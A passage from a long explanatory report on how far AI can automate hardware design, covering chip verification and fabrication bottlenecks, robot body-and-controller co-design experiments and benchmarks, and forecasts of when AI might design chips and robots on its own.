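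Verification takes up a larger share of the work. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* puts it at roughly half of project time, while *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) cites estimates of 60 to 70% of cost and schedule. If verification takes half of project time, making it 50 times as fast, the best case Synopsys advertises, would still make the whole project just under twice as fast.

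Manufacturing then adds time that design software barely affects. Wong and colleagues estimate 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to the first chips in one passage, and 3 to 4 months for fabrication in another. They also describe stress tests that run chips hot to expose early failures, which usually last 72 to 168 hours. Chips for cars and aircraft may need up to 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

The next table applies these times to an imaginary car chip with 40 weeks of design work.

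| Stage | Today | Layout 11 times as fast | All design 11 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 12 weeks | 1.1 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| Other design and verification | 28 weeks | 28 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| Fabrication | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Stress test | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Total | 58 weeks | 47.1 weeks | 21.6 weeks |

Faster layout alone makes the project 1.2 times as fast, while agents that speed up all the design work make it 2.7 times as fast. This supports Krishna and colleagues' argument that agents should cover the whole process up to tape-out. With all the design work sped up, the project takes 22 weeks, 18 of which are fabrication and testing.

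One respin would add at least another 12 weeks of fabrication, more than the 11 weeks saved by faster layout. A slow check that prevents a respin can therefore be worth more than a fast layout agent.

Wang made similar calculations for chips that go through manufacture and testing. If specification and RTL writing were four times as fast and verification twice as fast, the whole project would be 1.47 times as fast. In the most optimistic case, it would be twice as fast. The inputs are all assumptions, so the results show how the bottleneck limits the overall speedup but do not predict what companies will achieve.

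Repeated checks can also use up the time an agent saves. In another of Wang's examples, which uses arbitrary units of time, a change takes 20 units to write, 10 to review and 70 to check. Writing it 20 times as fast cuts the total from 100 units to 81. If the team can safely reuse three quarters of its earlier checks, and keeping track of them takes 4 units, the total falls to 32.5. Such reuse is risky when a small change has effects elsewhere. For example, a new line of code may move thousands of cells in the layout, which makes the old timing report out of date.

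Factories can also save some time. Customers who pay for priority can get their first wafers several weeks sooner. Wang reports that NVIDIA, TSMC and Synopsys have made some mask calculations 40 to 60 times as fast, but the wafers still need thousands of processing steps. While they wait for the chip, companies also write and test software on emulators.

### Which obstacles can better models remove?

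The table separates problems of ability from those set by physics, law or access to data, which even a designer who never made a mistake would face. For example, that designer would still have to wait for the factory.

| Obstacle | Would a perfect designer still face it? | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Design errors | No | Better models and independent checks |
| Vague requests | Partly | Agents that ask questions, and early prototypes |
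| Confidential process data | Yes | Agreements with factories, and models that run inside the company |
| Variation between parts | Yes | Measurements from suppliers and trial builds |
| Fabrication and stress tests | Yes | Fewer respins, or an FPGA instead of a new chip |
| Certification and liability | Yes | Strong evidence, clear contracts and changes in the law |

Some products avoid most of the fixed obstacles. If the storeroom sensor uses chips from a catalogue, it needs no masks or confidential process data, and a factory can replace a faulty circuit board in days or weeks. No one's life depends on its humidity readings. Wang suggests that routine use might likewise start with reusable blocks, well-defined accelerators and parts of FPGA systems. A chip for a car's brakes is much further from routine use than the sensor, even if the same agent designs both.

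## Can AI design a robot?

Software has designed simple moving robots since 2000. In November 2026, language-model agents designed small robots from a kit of standard parts. About two thirds of the designs that passed in simulation also crossed a real obstacle course. People still supplied the motors, electronics and other building blocks. The commercial robot makers that have described their methods mainly use AI to control the finished machine.

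### Why one change leads to another

Suppose the storeroom needs a small robot that lifts 1 kg boxes onto shelves. Its arm is 0.5 m long and has a 0.5 kg motor at the elbow, halfway along. When the arm is horizontal, the shoulder motor has to supply a turning force, or torque, of

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) × 9.8 ≈ 6.1 newton-metres,

ignoring the weight of the arm itself. If the engineer lengthens the arm to 0.7 m to reach a higher shelf, the torque rises to 8.6 newton-metres. The shoulder then needs a stronger motor, which weighs more and draws more current. The battery and the motor's circuit board may have to grow as well, and the base may need to be wider so that the robot doesn't tip over. The control program also needs new settings, because a longer arm is harder to start and stop.

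Engineers usually design the body first and then write or train a controller for it. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 100 studies, points out that the controller may then have to compensate for a poor body. But changing the body later takes a lot of work, because even a small change can make a trained controller useless.

### Searching for a body and a controller together

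Co-design means choosing the body and the controller together. Wang and colleagues write it as one search inside another:

best body = the ω that maximises R(π\*(ω), ω)

where π\*(ω) = the π that maximises R(π, ω)

Here ω is a body, π is a controller and R is the score, such as the distance the robot walks in ten seconds. The search runs in a loop:

1. Propose a body, including the number of limbs, their lengths and the positions of the motors.
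2. Train a controller for that body in simulation.
3. Score the body with its trained controller.
4. Keep the best bodies, change them and return to step 2.
5. Build the winner and test it.

A search that doesn't train a new controller for each body can reject good bodies. For example, a short-legged robot might walk at 1 metre per second, while a long-legged version falls over with the same controller. With a controller trained for its own body, the long-legged robot might reach 1.5 metres per second, but the search would already have discarded it.

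Training also makes co-design slow. If each controller takes an hour to train, testing 1,000 bodies takes 1,000 hours of computing. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026) lists systems that reduce this training time or its effects. Some pass a parent's controller on to its offspring, and others give a new body time to learn before it has to compete.

The score used to judge designs matters as much as the method used to search for them. *Debate2Create* (2025) gives the example of an agile body that merely crawls when the score penalises energy use. So the best body under one score may be a poor choice under another.

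### Robots that evolved in a computer

In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published simulated creatures whose bodies and controllers had evolved together. They were made of rectangular blocks connected by joints. A program kept the creatures that scored best, then copied, combined and randomly changed them. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows creatures from separate runs that selected for swimming, walking, jumping, following, or fighting over a green cube. Outtakes show unexpected ways to exploit the tests. For example, a tall creature can gain speed by falling over, so the test for walking has to rule this out.

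Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, built three physical robots from designs that had evolved in simulation. The building blocks were bars, motors that lengthen or shorten a bar, and artificial neurons to control the motors. Evolution started with 200 empty designs and ran for 300 to 600 generations, which took about 100,000 simulations. A design's score was the distance it moved in 12 cycles of its controller.

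A 3D printer then made each body in one piece, with working ball joints. People snapped in the motors. They had also written the simulator and designed the standard bar, joint and motor mount. The table compares the distances in simulation with those of the real robots, adjusted for their smaller size.

| Robot | Simulated distance | Real distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
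| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

All three robots moved as the simulation predicted, but two slipped on the floor. As a result, the slowest robot in simulation was the fastest in reality. The robots also had no sensors, so they could not react to anything. Maja Matarić, a robotics researcher at the University of Southern California, called the work "an amazing feat" in HPCwire's *SCIENCE & ENGINEERING NEWS* (2000), but said it was not at all clear how to design and make sensors in this way.

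Evolution simulates mostly bad designs. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023), a Northwestern University-led study, replaced evolution with a simulator that calculates how a small change to each part of the body would affect the robot's speed. The program can then improve all the parts at once instead of trying random changes.

Each design started as a soft block, 20 by 14 cm, with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. After ten simulations, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, the first robot reached half a body length per second. In 100 runs from different starting points, the average speed was 0.45 body lengths per second. Nobody had specified legs, but the holes moved or merged to leave two or three.

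Two further experiments showed why the program had to change shape and muscles together. The average speed was 0.31 body lengths per second when only the shape changed and the muscles stayed in their random positions, and 0.08 when only the muscles changed.

The researchers built one of the designs, and it moved significantly faster than a robot the program had not optimised. Designing it took seconds, but people still had to print moulds, cast two silicone halves and glue them together. An outside air supply inflated the muscles twice a second. The researchers coated the robot and the floor in cornstarch to match the friction in the simulator, and placed rails on both sides of the robot to keep it moving straight. According to Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), robots of this kind could only walk across a table.

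The same laboratory's later robots run outdoors. People designed a half-metre module made of two sticks joined by a sphere, which contains a motor, a battery and a circuit board. An evolutionary algorithm then chose how to combine the modules. Two modules alone allow almost 500 designs, Sam Kriegman, who leads the laboratory, told Reuters (*AI-designed 'metamachines' keep moving after damage*, 2026). The researchers assembled the best three-, four- and five-legged designs, which crossed gravel, mud, sand and tree roots and kept moving after losing a leg.

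These robots are much more capable than the silicone one, partly because people did more of the design. The algorithm combined modules that already worked, so it never had to choose a motor or fit a battery.

### Language models propose bodies

A language model can start from general knowledge about legs, wheels and levers instead of a random shape. In *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a model proposes a body together with the score used to train its controller, then refines the best pairs. The resulting robots did significantly better than human-engineered designs on eight simulated tasks. In *Debate2Create*, one agent changes the body, while another criticises the changes and writes the score.

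These results come from simulation, as do those of all five language-model systems in the survey by Wang and colleagues. One of the five, VLMgineer, designs tools for a robot arm and the movements to use them. Some systems based on diffusion, the method BrepGen uses for CAD solids, have been tested physically. The survey lists such tests for DiffuseBot, which generates soft robots, and for a system that generates grippers.

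Grippers are a practical place to start because engineers can attach a new one to an existing arm. But *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) notes that most co-design research is about how robots move around, and systematic work on handling objects has barely begun. It cites one earlier project that chose a soft gripper's stiffness together with the way it grasps. The resulting grippers outperformed manual designs in simulation and physical tests.

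### Why a simulated robot can fail on a real floor

A small error in a simulator, such as a wrong coefficient of friction, can ruin a design. A robot that drives all its wheels can climb a slope only if the tangent of the slope's angle is below the coefficient of friction. The limit is about 22 degrees for a coefficient of 0.4 and about 17 degrees for 0.3. If the simulator uses 0.4 and the real value is 0.3, a robot designed for a 20-degree ramp will climb it in simulation but slide back down the real one.

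Wang and colleagues list other causes, including materials that bend in complicated ways, noisy sensors, motor delays and imperfect manufacturing. A search makes the resulting errors more harmful, just as it does a neural surrogate's wrong predictions.

Researchers can measure the real parts and correct the simulator to match. They can also vary the friction, motor strength and timing between simulations, so that a design has to work across a range of conditions. Both methods help with known causes of mismatch between the simulator and the real robot, but a simulator that doesn't model loose joints won't show that a joint can come apart.

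### 135 robots built by hand

The most thorough physical test so far is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's *RoboBuilder* benchmark (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026). It asked four agents to design robots that cross ten obstacles, such as a wall, a gap, a seesaw and a rope, each at three levels of difficulty. The agents could use about 3,000 brick-compatible parts of 132 types, a few motors and a battery box, and they wrote a timed program for the motors. If an agent failed within 30 simulations, it got 30 more and could design a part for 3D printing.

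The researchers first needed a better simulator. Their original one used public data about the parts, and none of the 15 designs that passed in it crossed the real course in 44 attempts. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 improve the simulator by requesting simple measurements and comparing videos of real runs with the simulation. One connecting pin, for example, resisted less than a fifth of the torque that the original simulator assumed.

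In the main tests, published in November 2026, people built every design that passed in the improved simulator. The table's last column combines the other two.

| Difficulty | Tasks passed in simulation | Passing designs that worked for real | All tasks solved for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 77% | 75% |
| Medium | 70% | 68% | 48% |
| Hard | 48% | 42% | 20% |

In simulation, Opus 5.5 passed 80% of the 30 tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each passed 77%, and Sonnet 5.5 passed 53%. To pass, a robot had to succeed from three slightly different starts. The real-world test was fairly lenient, because a robot needed to cross only once in up to three attempts.

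The agents did far better than random search and a genetic algorithm, which passed no tasks with 30 simulations per task and at most 20% of the easy tasks with 300. Even 300 simulations is very few for evolution, since Lipson and Pollack used about 100,000. The comparison therefore shows that agents need few attempts, but evolution might still find such designs with more simulations.

Prior knowledge seems to explain much of the difference. Opus 5.5 passed with its first idea in 57% of its runs. The agents' robots included wheels with spokes that work like legs, and cable cars that hang from the rope. Engineers already know these mechanisms, but a large part of mechanical design is choosing a suitable one and making it work with the available parts. But knowledge alone was not enough. When a model had to answer in one go, without a simulator, it passed at most two tasks.

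For the easy and medium obstacles, each agent also received videos of its robots' real-world failures and could correct its own copy of the simulator before redesigning the robots. Opus 5.5, for example, saw its spoked wheels spinning against a ridge and lowered the simulated friction from 0.39 to 0.30. Its next robot used a different mechanism and crossed. One round of redesign reduced failures from 18 to 5 and raised the share of working designs from 73% to 93%. The agents had already seen the course, so these results measure how well they repair a design, not how well they would do on a new course.

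The agents had much more trouble designing one robot for all ten easy obstacles. Each agent had passed at least nine of them with separate robots, but the best combined robots crossed only six on the real courses. The design requirements conflict, since the wall requires a long reach, the bridge a narrow body and the rope a light one. When specialist agents designed a robot for each obstacle and another agent combined their ideas, the robots from three of the four models crossed seven obstacles in simulation, in the best of several setups.

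Most real products involve conflicts of this kind. The storeroom robot, for example, needs a long arm but also a base that fits between the shelves. Its builders would also want it to be easy to assemble, which the benchmark did not reward. The typical passing robot had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the simplest one that passed the same task, and would take about 80 minutes to build by hand.

These agents reach the third rung of the ladder of automation for small kit robots, because they turn a specification into a body and a program. They have not been shown to do the same for robots with custom motors or robots that have to sense their surroundings.

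### How companies design robots

Humanoid, a British company, has described how its engineers designed a commercial two-legged robot. They compared six leg arrangements in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, according to The Robot Report. They examined joint torques, mass distribution and stability, and used the results to choose the motors. In this account, engineers rather than AI compared the options.

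AI had a clearer role in the robot's control. The robot learned to walk through reinforcement learning, with 52.5 million seconds (about 600 days) of simulated practice that took two days to compute. Humanoid (2025) says the robot walked stably 48 hours after final assembly, and training in simulation could explain this speed. The company also says the robot went from initial design to working prototype in five months, compared with an industry average of 18 to 24 months, which is its own estimate for its competitors. The five months also depended on the company's engineers, suppliers and 3D modelling.

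The research robot ergoCub is a better example of software choosing part of a humanoid's body. Its engineers kept the joint arrangement of iCub3, an existing robot from the Italian Institute of Technology. A numerical optimiser then calculated the best limb lengths, using a model of the robot and a person lifting a load together, as *Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes. This is a narrow form of co-design, and it used no language model.

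Other companies may use AI in ways they have not described. They can already buy tools for parts of the job, such as topology optimisation, which can make a bracket lighter. But a bracket on a robot arm also has to survive repeated movement. An arm that moves once every five seconds, day and night, completes about 6.3 million cycles a year, and repeated loads can crack metal even when each is much smaller than a load it could carry once. Yadav (2026) argues in *How AI-Driven Design Tools Are Missing the Mechanical Reality of Robotics* that AI-generated designs still fall short in dealing with motion, variation and manufacturing.

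### Decisions that people still make

Agents now do several parts of robot design separately. In *ControlHarbor* (2026), agents write controllers for robot arms and legged robots whose physical design is fixed. *JARVIS* (2026) describes an agent that designs, builds and tests circuit boards from a request in plain language. None of the systems described here combines these abilities to take a robot from a stated need to a tested product. The table lists the main decisions that remain.

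| Decision | What a published system has done | What people still decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and their positions | Northwestern's algorithm combined modules that can sense | The sensors inside each module |
| Motors, gears and batteries | RoboBuilder's agents chose from a kit | Which models were in the kit |
| Circuit boards and wiring | The *JARVIS* agent designed and built boards | How the electronics fit into a robot's body |
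| Hands | Generative models produced grippers | The arm, and the range of objects to test |
| One body for many jobs | RoboBuilder's best robots crossed six of ten obstacles | Which jobs mattered and how to score them |
| Manufacture | Lipson and Pollack's software prepared bodies for printing | The standard joints and motor mounts |
| Safety and working life | RoboBuilder's robots had to cross a course once | Everything needed to work near people for years |

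For the storeroom robot, an engineer could ask an agent for several arm designs and test them in simulation. The engineer would then have to choose the motors and sensors, make sure the arm stops when it touches someone, and build a prototype to measure how much the arm bends when it holds a full box.

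## When could AI design the next generation of hardware by itself?

Few forecasts give a date for hardware that AI designs alone. Start-ups that want to automate chip design promise much shorter projects, usually without naming a year. Most forecasts with dates are about AI in general, and those made in 2026 range from 2027 to about 2050. Extending the trend in software tasks gives dates within that range, but its assumptions fit hardware poorly.

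### From years to weeks

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025. Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* reports that they aim to cut chip design from years to weeks. By January 2026, the company had raised $335 million at a $4 billion valuation, with fewer than ten employees.

Many chip companies are already "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay another company to make them. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* describes the next step as "designless", where a company could order a custom chip without employing chip designers. Another investor, Lightspeed, says that designing the most powerful chips now takes two to three years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars (*Investing in Ricursive Intelligence*, 2026). Cutting the time from two years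 to six weeks would make design about 17 times as fast.

These statements come from people who profit if others believe them, and none includes a year. The valuation doesn't indicate a year either, because an investor who sees a 10% chance that the company will be worth $40 billion can reasonably value it at $4 billion today while expecting it to fail.

Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an investment newsletter article, reports that AI is shortening chip design from the usual 18 to 24 months to less than a year. One of its main examples is OpenAI's Jalapeño, which took nine months, or 16 by a longer count. The article also predicts that companies that design whole chips with AI will take longer to earn money than those that sell agents to existing design teams.

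Chip companies buy such agents cautiously, according to the same article. In a typical pilot, fewer than ten engineers share four or five licences, and the company watches for 12 to 18 months before deciding whether to expand. At that pace, even an agent that worked perfectly today would not spread through the company's ordinary projects until about 2028.

Established vendors promise less. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, describes the planned model as a way for engineers to deliver more sophisticated chips faster, which assumes that engineers will still be involved.

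### Forecasts about AI in general

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI development. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That would include the desk work of chip, board and CAD engineers, although none of the methods listed in the update uses data on hardware design.

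| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about their own gains from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match today's estimated speed-up | February 2027 |

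The dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. An assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, influenced the forecasters most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

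Less than three months earlier, an acceleration this large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive model. Forecasters should revise their forecasts after such a surprise, but it also suggests that their models could be badly wrong again, in either direction. The group is also an advocate, urging companies to pause or slow frontier AI development.

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), gives much later dates. Respondents forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests.

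Part of the gap comes from timing, because the panel answered in April and May, before the strongest results of the year. An AI that could design any chip but performed worse than good trial lawyers would also not meet the survey's condition. "All white-collar work" is likewise broader than chip design, so both forecasts could be too late for chip design even if they are right about AI in general.

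### Extending the time-horizon trend

A simpler method is to measure how long a task AI can complete and extend the trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time skilled people spend on it. METR then fits a curve of an AI model's success rate against task length, and the model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, and the AI itself usually works much faster than the people did.

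In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the time until AI reaches a task of H hours is:

months = 3.6 × log₂(H / 27)

A 500-hour task, about three months of one engineer's work, is 4.2 doublings away, so AI would reach it in 15 months, in early 2028. A 200,000-hour project, the work of 100 engineers for a year, is 12.9 doublings away, so AI would reach it in nearly four years, in late 2030.

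On an exponential trend, a much larger project moves the date only a little. Krishna and colleagues write that a new chip takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months. If 300 people work for two years, they put in 1.2 million hours, six times as many as in the last example, which adds only nine months to the forecast.

Growth used to be slower, with a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that the newer pace was tenfold growth a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. Doubling every 3.6 months is the same tenfold yearly growth, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

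Short-term forecasts of this trend have done reasonably well. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her guess was much too low (Cotra, 2026). November's 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then. Her forecast covered one year and about two doublings, whereas the 200,000-hour forecast requires almost 13 doublings.

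### What could move the dates

ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in the human working times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

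Each doubling of task length may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose fairly steadily with each further doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The steady rise after 30 minutes supports extending the trend a little way, but it cannot show what happens at 200,000 hours, because nobody has tested a task that long.

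The largest dispute is over whether benchmark results carry over to real work. Naam compared benchmark time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From September benchmark scores, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. Critics have replied that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

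The next table shows how much this matters. It starts the trend in November 2026 from each of the two figures, once with the current doubling time and once with the older one.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | 500-hour task | 200,000-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | 2028 | 2030 |
| 27 hours | 7 months | 2029 | 2034 |
| 12 minutes | 3.6 months | 2030 | 2032 |
| 12 minutes | 7 months | 2033 | 2038 |

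Starting at 12 minutes adds about two years if the pace holds. For the large project, the slower pace adds a longer delay than that. The rows are not quite comparable, because the 12-minute figure requires 80% success and the 27-hour figure only 50%.

A 50% success rate is much too low for a chip that costs millions of dollars to manufacture, and retrying helps only on some tasks. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer with a reliable check could run such a model several times and keep a result that passes, but that wouldn't help with the tasks it always fails.

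METR's tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people timed on them had little background knowledge of the project, like a new employee. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. At the current pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year. If AI's horizon in chip design is 100 times shorter than in software, the dates would be two years later, and later still if it also grows more slowly.

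Models are weaker at tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). Choosing a chip's architecture is more like that task than like fixing a bug, because years can pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

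For some work, task length may be the wrong measure of difficulty. The Center for AI Safety rejected time-horizon analysis for the Remote Labor Index, where longer projects were no harder for agents. If the same is true of CAD, a 500-hour time horizon in software can't be used to predict when AI will automate CAD.

The extrapolation is too pessimistic in one respect. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it, and 100 engineers who spend a year on a chip have already split most of the work among themselves. Agents could do the same. If they could also coordinate the pieces, they might only need a horizon long enough for the largest piece that one person has to understand as a whole.

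### If AI designs the chips that run AI

Steady trends would be a poor guide if AI sped up its own development. Radical Ventures' *Ricursive Intelligence* argues that better chips designed by AI would run more powerful AI, which would then design even better chips.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a more detailed analysis published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, separates three feedback loops: better AI software, better chip technology and greater chip production. A company can improve its software using the chips it already owns, but it has to wait for better chips to be fabricated and for new factories to increase production. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that the two hardware loops would start more gradually, but could still become very fast even if software progress stalled.

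A calculation shows where this argument could fail. Suppose that a new chip takes 24 months to design and four to make, and that each generation does 1.5 times as much work per watt. Efficiency then grows by 19% a year:

1.5^(12/28) ≈ 1.19

If AI cuts the design time to one month, a generation takes five months instead of 28, and efficiency grows 2.7-fold each year:

1.5^(12/5) ≈ 2.65

That result assumes that every generation still brings the full improvement. Some of that improvement normally comes from a new manufacturing process, which a faster design agent does not provide. If each five-month generation brought only a 10% improvement, efficiency would grow by 26% a year, hardly faster than before. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on how much better design alone can still make the chips. Even if design were instant, each generation would take at least four months to fabricate,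 and a factory would still need time to replace the chips already in use.

Critics quoted by Peddie object that AI so far improves itself only on narrow tasks. Huxiu points to the slow feedback in chip design. A circuit that looks better after logic synthesis may be no better after placement and routing, and the agent can wait days for that result. Software gives much faster feedback. After Jalapeño came back from the factory, OpenAI's coding agent rewrote some of the programs that run AI models on it, and the new versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. That gain required no new hardware, so the software loop will probably speed up well before the chip loop.

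*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), also written for Forethought, takes the argument furthest by adding robots. It describes a stage in which AI directs human workers and a later one in which robots build factories and more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this robot economy could double in size about once a year with existing physical technology. At that rate, its output would grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

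This growth requires robots to do almost all the work, including mining and making motors and chips. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, output per worker could rise at most tenfold before the supply of people became the limit. The physical robots that agents had designed by November 2026 were built by hand from kits, so nobody has come close to demonstrating the first step of this loop.

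### Dates for parts, boards, chips and robots

The table below applies the fastest and slowest cases from the earlier table to five kinds of design. The hours for the part come from the median project in the Remote Labor Index, and the hours for the board come from the quote for laying out the Project Speedrun computer by hand. The hours for the other three are rough assumptions: five engineers for six months, 50 for two years and 300 for two years.

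| Design | Human work | Fastest case | Slowest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine mechanical part | 11.5 hours | Already reached | 2030 |
| Layout of a complex circuit board | 428 hours | 2028 | 2033 |
| Chip block | 5,000 hours | 2029 | 2035 |
| Humanoid robot | 200,000 hours | 2030 | 2038 |
| Leading chip | 1.2 million hours | 2031 | 2040 |

The fastest case for routine parts is already wrong, because the best agent does good enough work on 41.3% of paid freelance projects, not most of them. That success rate was 2.5% 13 months earlier, so the odds of success rose about 27-fold. If the odds kept rising at that rate, agents would succeed on 90% of projects by about September 2027, or by mid-2028 at half the rate. Improved harnesses caused some of the rise, and most of the projects are not CAD, so a reasonable range for routine parts with a complete brief is 2027 to 2030.

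The 2028 to 2033 estimate for circuit boards covers only layout from a finished schematic. Agents should manage simple two-layer boards earlier, since they already route most of them. A complete board also needs requirements, a correct circuit and a working prototype, and the 428 hours don't include time for any of these.

The method looks too pessimistic for chip blocks. An agent designed the VerTQ accelerator in 80 hours, and Krishna and colleagues estimate that a human team would have needed months. VerTQ appeared in May 2026, almost three years before the earliest date in the table. Peddie reports that an AI system also produced the firmware, drivers and low-level programs for the Redwood accelerator in under two weeks. One success does not establish a 50% success rate, and developers choose which designs to publish. Still, where engineers have a trusted reference model to test against,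 agents could plausibly design most blocks by 2027 or 2028. They might not be able to design blocks with entirely new functions until the 2030s.

Krishna and colleagues also say that the new version of their system handles tasks 80 times larger than the first version did about four months earlier, which would be a doubling roughly every three weeks. They rebuilt the harness and switched to newer models in between, so this jump is weak evidence of the future pace.

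The range of dates is widest for leading chips. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI may be able to do all the design work before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would put that level of general ability near 2050, and the extrapolation gives 2031 to 2040. These dates are for the design, and the first chips would come months later, after fabrication and testing, or later still if the design needed a correction.

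The evidence for any date is weakest for robots. METR's tasks take place entirely on a computer, and the Forecasting Research Institute's question excluded physical occupations. Designers have to build a robot, watch it fail and build it again, and 200,000 hours of desk work does not include the time spent waiting for those builds and tests. For a humanoid that works safely near people, 2030 is better read as the earliest plausible date than as the start of a likely range, and none of these forecasts supports a latest date.
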